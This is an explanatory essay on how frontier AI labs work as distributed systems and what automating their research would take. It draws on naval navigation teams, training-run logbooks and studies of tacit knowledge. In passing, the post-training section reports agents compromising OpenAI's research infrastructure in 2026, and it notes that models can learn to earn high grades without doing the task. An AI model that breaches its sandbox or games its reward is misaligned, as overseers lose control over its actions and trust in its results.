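# Frontier AI labs as distributed cognitive systems and what automating their research would require

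## Distributed cognition and the argument for an intelligence explosion

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the best current capability. A new model depends on the lab's researchers, but also on a large body of shared code, a great deal of computing hardware, tests of whether a change has helped, and a division of labour that nobody may have written down in full. The leading labs now want AI systems to do their research. How close that is depends in part on whether research today is the work of individual researchers or of the larger arrangement of people, machines and habits in which they work.

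In cognitive science, distributed cognition is the view that some problems are solved by a system of people, tools and procedures as a whole, and that researchers should study this problem-solving at the level of the system rather than one person at a time. The standard example comes from the bridge of a warship.

### Fixing a ship's position

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist employed as a civilian scientist at a US Navy research centre in San Diego, was free to study whatever he liked. He chose navigation because he had navigated racing yachts. He recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he began by thinking about how individuals reason in their ordinary surroundings. He did not realize how much it mattered that the navigation team reasoned together until after his first study period at sea.

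Most of the time, one person navigates a naval ship. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations can be too much for any one person, so a team takes over, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. On the helicopter carrier *Palau* (Hutchins's pseudonym for the ship), the team had up to ten members and usually repeated the same cycle every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) outlines this cycle.

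Two observers stand on opposite sides of the ship, and the team has already picked the landmarks. A crew member signals over the intercom when to take the bearings. An observer turns his alidade, a telescopic sight, until a hairline falls on the landmark, and reads the number where the hairline crosses a scale of degrees. The gyrocompass, a motor-driven compass that settles on true north, orients the scale, so the number is the landmark's true direction from the ship. The observer reports the number over a telephone circuit to the bridge, where the recorder writes it in the bearing log and repeats it aloud. The plotter, standing beside him, sets it on a hoey, a protractor-like instrument, and draws a line through the landmark's symbol on the chart. The ship must lie on that line. Another landmark gives another line, and the ship should be where the two cross.

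The observer only has to find the right tower or pier and read a scale on time. He doesn't need to know where the ship is or, because he has a gyrocompass, where north is. Seifert and Hutchins write that, for him, a bearing may be no more than three digits. The plotter has to treat those digits as a direction, but he never needs to see the tower, because surveyors have already fixed its place on the chart, and with the hoey he doesn't have to work out the geometry. Done in the right order, these steps compute the ship's position, even though each one "is a trivial task for the person who performs it", as Hutchins puts it in a passage that the philosopher Olle Blomberg quotes in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*.

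Procedures can hold knowledge in the same way as instruments. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter that Hutchins published in 1990, describes a rule that makes a ship's speed easier to find without making the navigator better at algebra. Instead of working out the speed algebraically, he takes two fixes three minutes apart, measures the distance between them in yards, and divides by 100 to get the speed in knots. This works because a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship moving at one knot covers about 101 yards in that time. Somebody had to notice this once, but everyone who has since learned the rule can use it, whether or not they know why it works.

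The team's reliability also depends heavily on how its members fit together. Seifert and Hutchins observed and recorded teams at work on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, yet the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors before anyone outside could notice. One reason is that the plotter always draws three lines, although two are enough to give a position. Because no measurement is perfect, the three lines enclose a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes it larger. Another reason is that novices start by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting, which is also the path that the information takes. Whoever receives a wrong number has therefore usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think that nobody intended this match between careers and data. By observing the teams closely, they could explain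 how the teams caught errors, but without an experiment they could not determine how much worse the teams would have done with, say, specialists hired straight into each post.

### The loss of the gyrocompass

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes what happened when a ship's navigation team could no longer follow the routine that naval manuals prescribe. An engineering failure disabled the gyrocompass while the ship, a large one, was entering harbour. The alidades could then give a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow, so the team had to calculate each true bearing by adding four numbers: the ship's heading by the magnetic compass, the error that the ship's metal causes in that compass, the local difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing called in by the observer. They had to do this for three landmarks, then start again a few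 minutes later, while the ship kept moving.

The work was rather chaotic at first. The plotter and the recorder kept changing how they split the arithmetic, and for more than twenty fixes they left out the correction for the ship's metal, until they realized that the omission was causing large errors. The plotter fetched a calculator when he could no longer keep up in his head. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to the chapter in which Hutchins retells the episode, reports 13 different orderings of the terms. After about thirty fixes, the pair settled into a stable pattern. Three of the four numbers are the same for every landmark in a given fix, so they added those three once, kept the subtotal, and needed only one more addition per landmark.

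Hutchins argues that nobody planned this new division of mental labour. He grants that the men thought some of the changes through, but says the division grew out of small adjustments, as each man responded to what looked like his own immediate problem, whether that was a number he already had in mind or one that his neighbour had just read out. None of them was working from a picture of the whole team's activity. Hutchins says the organization discovered the solution before any participant did. The men may have understood it afterwards, once they were already using it.

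That phrase is stronger than the case requires. On a plainer reading, the team was working in a good way before anyone could have described it. One well-recorded example is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it happens or whether it would happen with a harder problem. Four numbers can be arranged in only a limited number of ways, and these men had the same training and could hear each other. Still, the example is a reason to be cautious about trying to copy an organization from its documents or from interviews with its staff. Part of what makes an organization work may be tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down, and part may be a pattern between people that none of them has ever been aware of.

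### Abilities without a mind

This literature mixes two claims that need different amounts of support. The modest claim is that a system of people and tools can have abilities that none of its members has. For example, the navigation team can fix a large ship's position every three minutes in a crowded harbour, which no sailor on it could do alone. The strong claim is that the system itself thinks. Blomberg points out that Hutchins leans towards the strong claim, crediting the team with perception, memory and even confirmation bias and denying, though not entirely consistently, that these are figures of speech. The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, went further and took it to show that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals.

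Philosophers have resisted this. Robert Rupert, whose objections Blomberg sets out, allows that such a team may be a computational system of a sort but sees no gain in calling it a cognitive one. For the team to have a mind, the marks and messages passing through it would have to be mental representations, and on several well-known theories of mental representation they are not. A pencil line on a chart is a conventional sign that prompts a thought in the plotter when he looks at it. Critics add that what the members do and say to one another explains everything the team does, so treating the team as a further thinker adds nothing to the explanation. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa hold that the processes that bear the mark of the cognitive happen, as a matter of fact, only in brains. Ronald Giere keeps the term distributed cognition but treats it as a technical label for a system that produces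 knowledge, and he says the knowledge of where the ship is exists in the plotter's head.

Blomberg himself tentatively suggests a reply for the defenders. If a system computes with some states that are not representations for any of its members, it might be useful to treat the whole system as a kind of agent. He does not claim that this has been shown, and the navigation team looks like a poor candidate, since somebody on the bridge can read every number that matters.

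The outcome of this debate does not change what automating research would require. Even if the critics are right that a full explanation of the fix mentions only sailors, their instruments and what passes between them, a navy that wants to automate the fix must still keep or replace the observers, the compass, the chart and the order of the steps. A machine that can do only the plotter's job will not fix the ship's position. This argument needs only the modest claim. Blomberg reaches a compatible conclusion, that someone who wants to understand a particular work setting, and the part technology could play in it, can follow how information moves through the system without settling whether the system has a mind.

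A company's abilities in this modest sense are called organizational capability, meaning what an organization can reliably do through its routines, tools, roles and shared knowledge, beyond the separate skills of its members. How much of an AI lab's competence is of this kind is an empirical question. Comparison with a ship can't settle it, because a fix of the ship's position has a correct answer and the team finds out within minutes if it has gone wrong, while research often lacks both advantages. Blomberg cites a suggestion by Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi that the distributed cognition approach best suits highly structured systems with an evident overall goal. He also lists studies that apply it to a neuroscience laboratory and to teams of programmers, which are closer to the work of an AI lab.

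### The loop from AI research to better AI

Following the argument for an intelligence explosion requires a few terms from model development. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. Post-training then turns the model into a system that follows instructions and does useful work. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it to favour whatever led to success. A computing cluster is a large set of specialised chips wired together to work on one job. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, which lets it write and run code and carry out multi-step tasks.

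Much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so agents make it conceivable that AI research could become a feedback loop. AI systems do research that yields a better AI system, which the lab then uses for further research. Because the new system is more capable, or because the same hardware can run more copies of it, the lab now has better or more researchers, and the next improvement should take less time. A software-only intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by this loop while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed.

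The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, give a current version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They focus on software because it allows a fast feedback loop. A lab can put an improved model to work almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. They acknowledge that technologies have fed on themselves before, as when better chips ran better tools for designing chips. The difference may be that AI systems might eventually do all of the research, whereas engineers still had to design the chips.

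The loop does not have to accelerate. If ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows, progress fades. Economists express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort. To estimate it, they must first choose what to measure as the input, usually the number of researchers.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research workforce OpenAI could run. They calculate that the company has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models working for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens on average, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they put the workforce at between 2 million and 200 million,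 compared with the thousands of researchers a frontier company now employs. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level research ability will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

Even the bottom of that range would be an enormous workforce. But the unit is a day of one researcher's work on a scored task that someone else has already defined. It leaves out choosing the task, deciding whether to trust the score, and getting the result into the next large training run, in which a new model is fitted on a cluster, often over months. Historical estimates of research effort also tend to count individual researchers. One that Chan and colleagues rely on measures labour by the number of different people who published papers in a field, and they warn that this proxy could mislead in either direction.

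They take organization into account. Their definition of a software advance includes better research management, and the things they say could slow the loop include duplicated effort, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. They acknowledge that data on the resistant tasks are lacking. But they treat all of these as frictions that hold back a workforce whose size has already been worked out. If we studied a lab the way Hutchins studied the ship, we would start with the whole process that turns ideas into a better model, and then ask what each researcher adds to it.

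### A person or an organization

Whether automating a lab's research means automating a person or an organization depends on where the lab's competence lies. If it lies mostly in the researchers, an AI system that matches a good researcher is the decisive step, and multiplying that system's output by a few million is a reasonable first estimate of what comes next. But the same system fills only one role if much of the competence lies in the organization around the researchers. A million extra plotters would not have fixed the *Palau*'s position any sooner, because they would all have been waiting for the same three bearings.

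AI systems need not, however, reproduce a lab as it now stands, with its teams, meetings and career ladders. A satellite receiver gives a ship's position without observers, a bearing log or a hoey. Its designers reproduced what the navigation team achieved without copying how the team was organized, although the receiver does depend on satellites and ground stations that other organizations run. AI systems might likewise get from an idea to a better model by a route that no human lab would take. Two overloaded sailors arrived at a new division of labour in about thirty fixes, with no plan and while the ship was under way, so large groups of agents might also find workable arrangements that nobody designed for them. The sailors could see from the triangle on the chart, every few minutes, how well they were doing, and a group of agents would need similar feedback on its research.

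## How a frontier lab turns an idea into a better model

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab thinks the next model would learn more if the lab removed more near-duplicate documents from its training text. Web text contains many copies, and training on the tenth copy of a page uses computing time that could be spent on new text. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes a filter that Meta used for its language model OPT-175B, which removed a document if its measured similarity to another was 95% or more. Suppose the researcher wants to lower this threshold to 80%, which might mean changing one number in the code. Testing whether the change helps, and getting it into a released model if it does, takes much longer, and other people do most of that work.

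OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an idea becomes part of a model. Researchers design an improvement and write evaluations, the tests or measurements a lab uses to decide whether a model or a change to it is better. They build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. OpenAI adds that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

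Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has a more detailed list of the work. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) takes its name from a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. That database is too coarse for the purpose: the first task it lists for computer research scientists is, roughly, to analyse problems and solve them with hardware and software. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore compiled more than sixty narrower tasks, from a literature review and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six phases:

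- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where resources go.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, the hardware beneath them, and serving the model to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, how released models behave, and work from outside the lab.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

A single change goes through these phases more than once. The first small test of the deduplication idea will need a decision, a design, code, a run, an analysis and a message to colleagues, and a larger test will need all of them again.

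The full list is in a companion document to the post. Under "run", for example, one group of tasks is watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the runs back on course. The authors split a task whenever AI could plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They tried to divide the work more finely where it requires research taste, the ability to judge which problems, experiments and results deserve effort. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe.

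They also rate how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a human drives, and at 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective and the whole list a first attempt, and they published it in Epoch AI's newsletter for more opinionated or informal pieces. They warn that future AI systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, in which case the list would miss what matters. For instance, human researchers write memos of their main findings, but AI systems may share theirs differently. OpenAI has used the list, as a description of how people work now, to sort its agents' work.

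### Getting computing time

The researcher first needs time on a cluster of GPUs, the chips on which most labs train their models. The researcher submits a proposal, and senior people decide whether to allocate the time. Computing time is expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes how OpenAI rations computing power. Researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that, over the preceding months, researchers who did not work on language models often had requests refused or got too little to validate their research. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected. Mark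 Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's computing and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the majority Chen described may include long-term work on language models, while the complaints concern other research. Neither side gave figures for individual teams.

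According to the same report, Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to him said the leadership rejected his appeals for more computing power and staff. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who thought the company's existing language-model architecture was more promising, and Tworek left in January. Pachocki may well have been right, but when a lab turns an idea down, it doesn't collect the evidence that would show whether it should have, so mistakes at this step can last for years.

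If one project cannot use its GPUs, other projects are waiting to use them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total. One week at one company is weak evidence, but OpenAI's researchers also reported anecdotally that they found other uses for the GPUs. So testing the deduplication filter means giving up whatever experiment would otherwise have run on the same chips.

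### Small experiments

After receiving an allocation, the researcher writes the new filter, or asks an agent to write it, and makes two versions of a small training set. The researcher then trains a small model on each version, keeping everything else the same, and compares the results. The usual metric is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, preferably text it has not seen before.

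When an experiment goes wrong, the cause is often a bug. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives an early account of this work, based on interviews with eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industrial labs. Six of them stressed how much a project depends on its initial idea and plan, though these took far less dedicated time than engineering and debugging. One put debugging at perhaps 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. Another asked what to conclude when an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure, since the architecture might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then and the proportions have surely shifted, but a failed experiment is still ambiguous in this way, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

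That second interviewee dealt with a stubborn bug by going back to a single machine, checking that a model trained there as expected, and then adding one new element at a time. This works only if the team has kept a result it can trust for comparison. An experiment-tracking system stores such results with the code version, data and settings behind each run. The tools can be simple; one of Owen's interviewees kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when they would run. Past runs also show how much two models differ when only the random starting point has changed. If the loss typically varies by half a percent, a drop of a third of a percent is not yet evidence that a filter helps.

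The training text also reflects earlier decisions. Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because some of them made training less stable in a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The final model had 175 billion. They also kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which shrank that source by about 66%. Anyone who trains on the finished text benefits from these choices without knowing about them, as a navigator can use the three-minute rule without knowing why it works. However, people may forget the reason for a choice. A researcher can change the 95% threshold without much worry if it began as a guess, but if somebody chose it after a failed run, the researcher needs the record of that run.

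Researchers also depend on colleagues who maintain the shared systems. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and the company links the decline to its coding agents.

### Checking that the model is better

Suppose the stricter filter lowers the loss. The lab still has to find out whether the model has improved at anything the lab cares about, so the researcher runs both small models through a suite of evaluations. But if copies of the test material remain in the training text, the old model may score well because it has memorized them. Stricter deduplication removes more of those copies, which can make the new model look worse.

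Zhang and colleagues had to rule out a leak of this kind. OPT-175B did surprisingly well on a set of test conversations, so they searched the training text for the first conversation in the set and found no overlap. They then tested the model on a second set, which had never been made public, and it did well again. On another benchmark, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published results even by running GPT-3 themselves, and they suspected that their evaluation method differed from the original. They attributed some other erratic scores to small test sets. The smallest had 56 examples, so one more correct answer raised the score by almost two percentage points.

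A good evaluation suite incorporates a lot of experience like this, in the choice of questions, their exact wording and the checks for known traps. But once every candidate scores near the maximum on a test, a lab can no longer use it to choose between them, and somebody has to write a harder one. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from a success rate of roughly 20% to saturating the benchmark in fifteen months.

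### From small models to large ones

A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may harm it. Engineers on OPT-175B ran into this problem. A programme from the @Scale engineering conferences lists the limits of transferring results from small experiments among the topics of a talk on building the model. One of Owen's interviewees described the reverse, a training method that fails on small models but works on large ones.

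Deduplication could easily fail at this step. A small run uses a small fraction of the available text, so a stricter filter still leaves it enough. But the main run may need nearly all of the text, and a stricter filter could force the lab to train on the same documents several times, which is what the researcher wanted to avoid.

To reduce this risk, a lab can train a series of models, each larger than the last, and fit a scaling law to the results. This is a formula that relates loss to the amount of computing. A common form is

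L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and E is the loss that would remain however much computing the lab used. The researcher finds E, a and b by fitting the curve to actual runs. For an illustration with invented numbers, let C count multiples of the smallest run and let E be the same for both recipes. The old recipe has a = 1 and b = 0.050, and the new one has a = 0.97 and b = 0.045. In the smallest run, the new recipe's loss above E is 3% lower. But the old recipe improves slightly faster with scale, so the curves cross at about 440 times the computing of the smallest run. At 10,000 times, the new recipe is about 1.6% worse.

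The two exponents differ by only 0.005, and detecting a difference that small takes many careful runs. A lab's own earlier runs help greatly, because a scaling law fitted to another group's models reflects that group's data, architecture and training code, any of which can change the curve. A lab that has already trained a long series of models on its own systems has more points to fit than a newcomer using the same formula, and its researchers also know how far off their earlier forecasts were.

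This step produces a forecast with a margin of error. Someone still has to decide how large the predicted gain must be to justify the risk of including the change in the main run.

### Merging the changes

By this point other teams have promising changes too. Each team has tested its own change against the old recipe, but the main run has to use them together, and the gains may not add up. If another team has written a filter for low-quality pages, and most near-duplicates are low-quality pages, the two filters will delete many of the same documents. Two changes that are harmless separately may also make training unstable when combined. Ten candidate changes make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, far too many to test at large scale, so the people who assemble the recipe have to guess which interactions are worth testing.

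A lab can limit the risk by changing little. Zhang and colleagues largely copied the design and settings of GPT-3, partly to make instability less likely. A tested recipe is therefore valuable even if nobody knows which of its settings matter. But a lab has to change something in the recipe if it wants a better model than its last one.

People also have to check that each change does what its author claims and does not break a colleague's code. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code. Six of Owen's eight interviewees also said communication was important in their work, mostly informal exchanges within a project, and one said that open questions about ongoing projects could block the work.

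### The main training run

The main run uses the merged recipe to train a base model on a large cluster over weeks or months. Software handles most of the run while engineers monitor it. The GPUs usually train in step with one another, so a single failed chip can stop thousands. To limit the damage, the system regularly saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint. After a failure, the engineers or their software remove the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing any progress made since then.

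Meta has published unusually full records of this work, including the daily logbook of OPT-175B, which it released in 2022 (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*). Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by their estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, the team paused the run, ran diagnostics to find the bad machines, took them out of service and resumed from a checkpoint. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports over 40 interruptions in one two-week period of the records. *OPT-175B*, a web page based on the same records, gives a calculated uptime of only 51.7% to 58.9%.

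Besides the machine failures, the loss sometimes diverged, climbing when it should have kept falling. The team found that the run could recover if they restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model. They chose the checkpoint using two internal signals that tended to become abnormal when the loss diverged. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the model, but progress stalled and they switched back. Repeating a two-month run to isolate the effect of each intervention would have cost far too much, so even the full logbook cannot show which ones were necessary.

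Two years later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Effective training time still stayed above 90%, and software handled all but three interruptions without significant manual work. The engineers also had to deal with effects that barely appear on a small cluster. The run's speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips, and tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power use at the same moment.

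*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives more recent figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Effective training time was 95–97%, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day for the whole job if each server holds the usual eight GPUs. Llama 3's training had about eight unexpected interruptions a day on half as many GPUs, so the rate per server has fallen by around 40% if the two teams counted interruptions the same way.

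Engineers still have to deal with faults that software cannot diagnose, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without any error signal. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In the job with 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. They detected the silent errors through evaluations of the model, so the tests a lab uses to judge whether an idea works can also reveal a broken machine. The engineers then built a single-server version of the training process that should give exactly the same result every time, which helps expose faulty servers.

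These faults complicate the test of the deduplication filter. If the loss jumps on the twentieth day, the engineers have to work out whether the jump was caused by a bad chip, the new data, or the new data interacting with somebody else's change.

Groups outside the frontier labs have had less of this machinery. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models of up to 40 billion parameters, with the team submitting a new job by hand after every interruption. It notes that a standard feature of the scheduling software could have reduced this work, so the team had the idea but, unlike Meta, did not have a system that already worked on its cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training on 480 GPUs, with four spare servers kept beside the 60 in use. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that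 existing training software lacked automatic recovery, so developers usually restarted interrupted jobs themselves.

### Post-training and release

Post-training turns the base model into candidates for release, using collections of examples, tasks and ways to grade the answers. During reinforcement learning, the model may write and run code, so the lab needs containers, which are isolated software environments for doing this. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work, although part of the fall came from a two-week pause that OpenAI imposed on training its latest models for deployment.

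Post-training can shrink the filter's benefit if it brings a slightly better base model and a slightly worse one to about the same level. It can also go wrong when a model learns to earn a high grade without doing the task.

OpenAI says people there still decide whether to deploy a model. They can draw on the company's safety tests and sometimes an outside evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR published it. After release, other engineers have to keep the service fast and available, which is a separate group of tasks in Epoch's list.

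By then nobody can observe the deduplication filter's effect directly, because the new model differs from the previous one in many ways at once and the lab is unlikely to pay for a second full run without the filter. The evidence for the filter is still the small experiments and the scaling forecast. The navigation team could judge each fix by the size of a triangle, but a lab has only indirect evidence about most of the changes that went into a model, even though it can judge the finished model fairly well.

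Users of the released model supply material for new tests. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from December 2025, that its older tests for disallowed content had become relatively saturated, so it built harder ones with conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. An outside group could copy the method but would not have the conversations.

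## Unwritten know-how and whether it moves with people

Suppose an engineer sees the loss jump during a large training run, decides to wait an hour before restarting from a checkpoint, and turns out to be right. If a colleague asks how she knew, she may mention a faulty rack of machines that has caused the same jump before, or she may only be able to say that the curve didn't look dangerous.

Knowledge like hers can stay unwritten for different reasons. Perhaps nobody has bothered to record that the rack is faulty, although one sentence would do. A lab may also keep some knowledge secret, such as its training data mix. And the engineer may have a feel for loss curves that she couldn't put into words. Knowing about the rack and having a feel for loss curves both count as tacit knowledge, but they pose very different problems for automation.

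A lab that wants AI systems to do its research can ask someone to write the sentence about the rack, or let an agent read the maintenance records. It can show its own agents the data mix it keeps secret from rivals. The feel for loss curves is harder to pass on because there is no text to hand over. People learn such skills by practising, often beside someone who already has them, and machine learning systems also learn from examples what nobody knows how to write down as rules. But practice requires many attempts, with feedback on each, and in AI research one attempt can take anything from a few minutes on a single chip to months on a large cluster.

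### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories tried to learn from one another how to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. High pressure gives a more powerful beam, but it also makes the electric discharge that drives the laser collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this problem in 1968 but kept the result secret for military reasons until 1970.

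The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory had learned the skill, since its laser either worked or didn't.

In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser using only written sources, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people who had a working laser, or by exchanging staff. He mapped twelve links along which useful knowledge had travelled, and four of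 them involved somebody moving for a long period, such as on a visiting fellowship or student placement.

Some of the difficulty was ordinary secrecy. A member of Origin told him that a published article always shows that you have done the thing but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it. No laboratory refused a visit outright, but some showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor could miss whatever he didn't think to ask about.

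Openness would not have been enough, because the people with a working laser often did not know what made it work. One of them had four theories that contradicted one another. Only his earlier experience let a scientist at Origin see that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then thought insignificant. Laboratories could also worry about details that did not matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely.

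Anyone who knows the facts about the transformer and the banister rail can explain each in a sentence. The source laboratories didn't know which details mattered and could find out only by comparing lasers that differed. Some tacit knowledge is less mysterious than the term suggests, since a laboratory with enough time and spare parts could have discovered both facts by changing one component at a time.

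Other episodes in Collins's study look more like skill that is hard to describe. Two respondents told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser. One British group built what they thought was an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. Collins concludes that a scientist's skill and culture are an integral part of what is known. But a middleman might also fail to teach others because he has never noticed some detail like the transformer, and the interviews do not distinguish this from a skill that nobody could have explained to him.

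He does not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from publications. He mentions a later article that gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build from it, but its members began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. He also says the case is probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was new and much of the skill involved visible apparatus.

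The delay can be much longer than it was for the laser. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that it took until 1999 for Western scientists to repeat Russian measurements, made about twenty years earlier, of how slowly vibrations die away in a piece of sapphire. The Western scientists had spent only some of those years trying, and Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

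### Copying a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a laboratory cannot make one on a bench in a few days. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the weapons' history and their designers' recollections to argue that if the designers died without training successors, anyone who later wanted the weapons would partly have to reinvent them. The practical skill of turning physics into a weapon might be lost even if the physics textbooks survived.

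One piece of evidence is how long it took to copy the first atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, write that Soviet designers set out to copy it. The designers included some of Europe's most sophisticated physicists, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years don't measure missing know-how alone.

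Britain is a better test of whether know-how moves with people, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. They had experience that Fuchs's documents could not give the Soviet designers. Yet the British copy also took longer than the original, ran into many practical problems, and ended up with a significantly different design. A few experienced people evidently did not bring back everything that several thousand staff at Los Alamos had worked out together. Britain's programme was also much smaller, which would have slowed it down however much its scientists remembered.

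The American weapons laboratories later put much of their knowledge into computer programs, some up to a million lines long. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted to Mackenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists who interviewed them, that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The sociologists estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. The designers had some interest in believing they were hard to replace, but they were also best placed to know when a program's answer was wrong.

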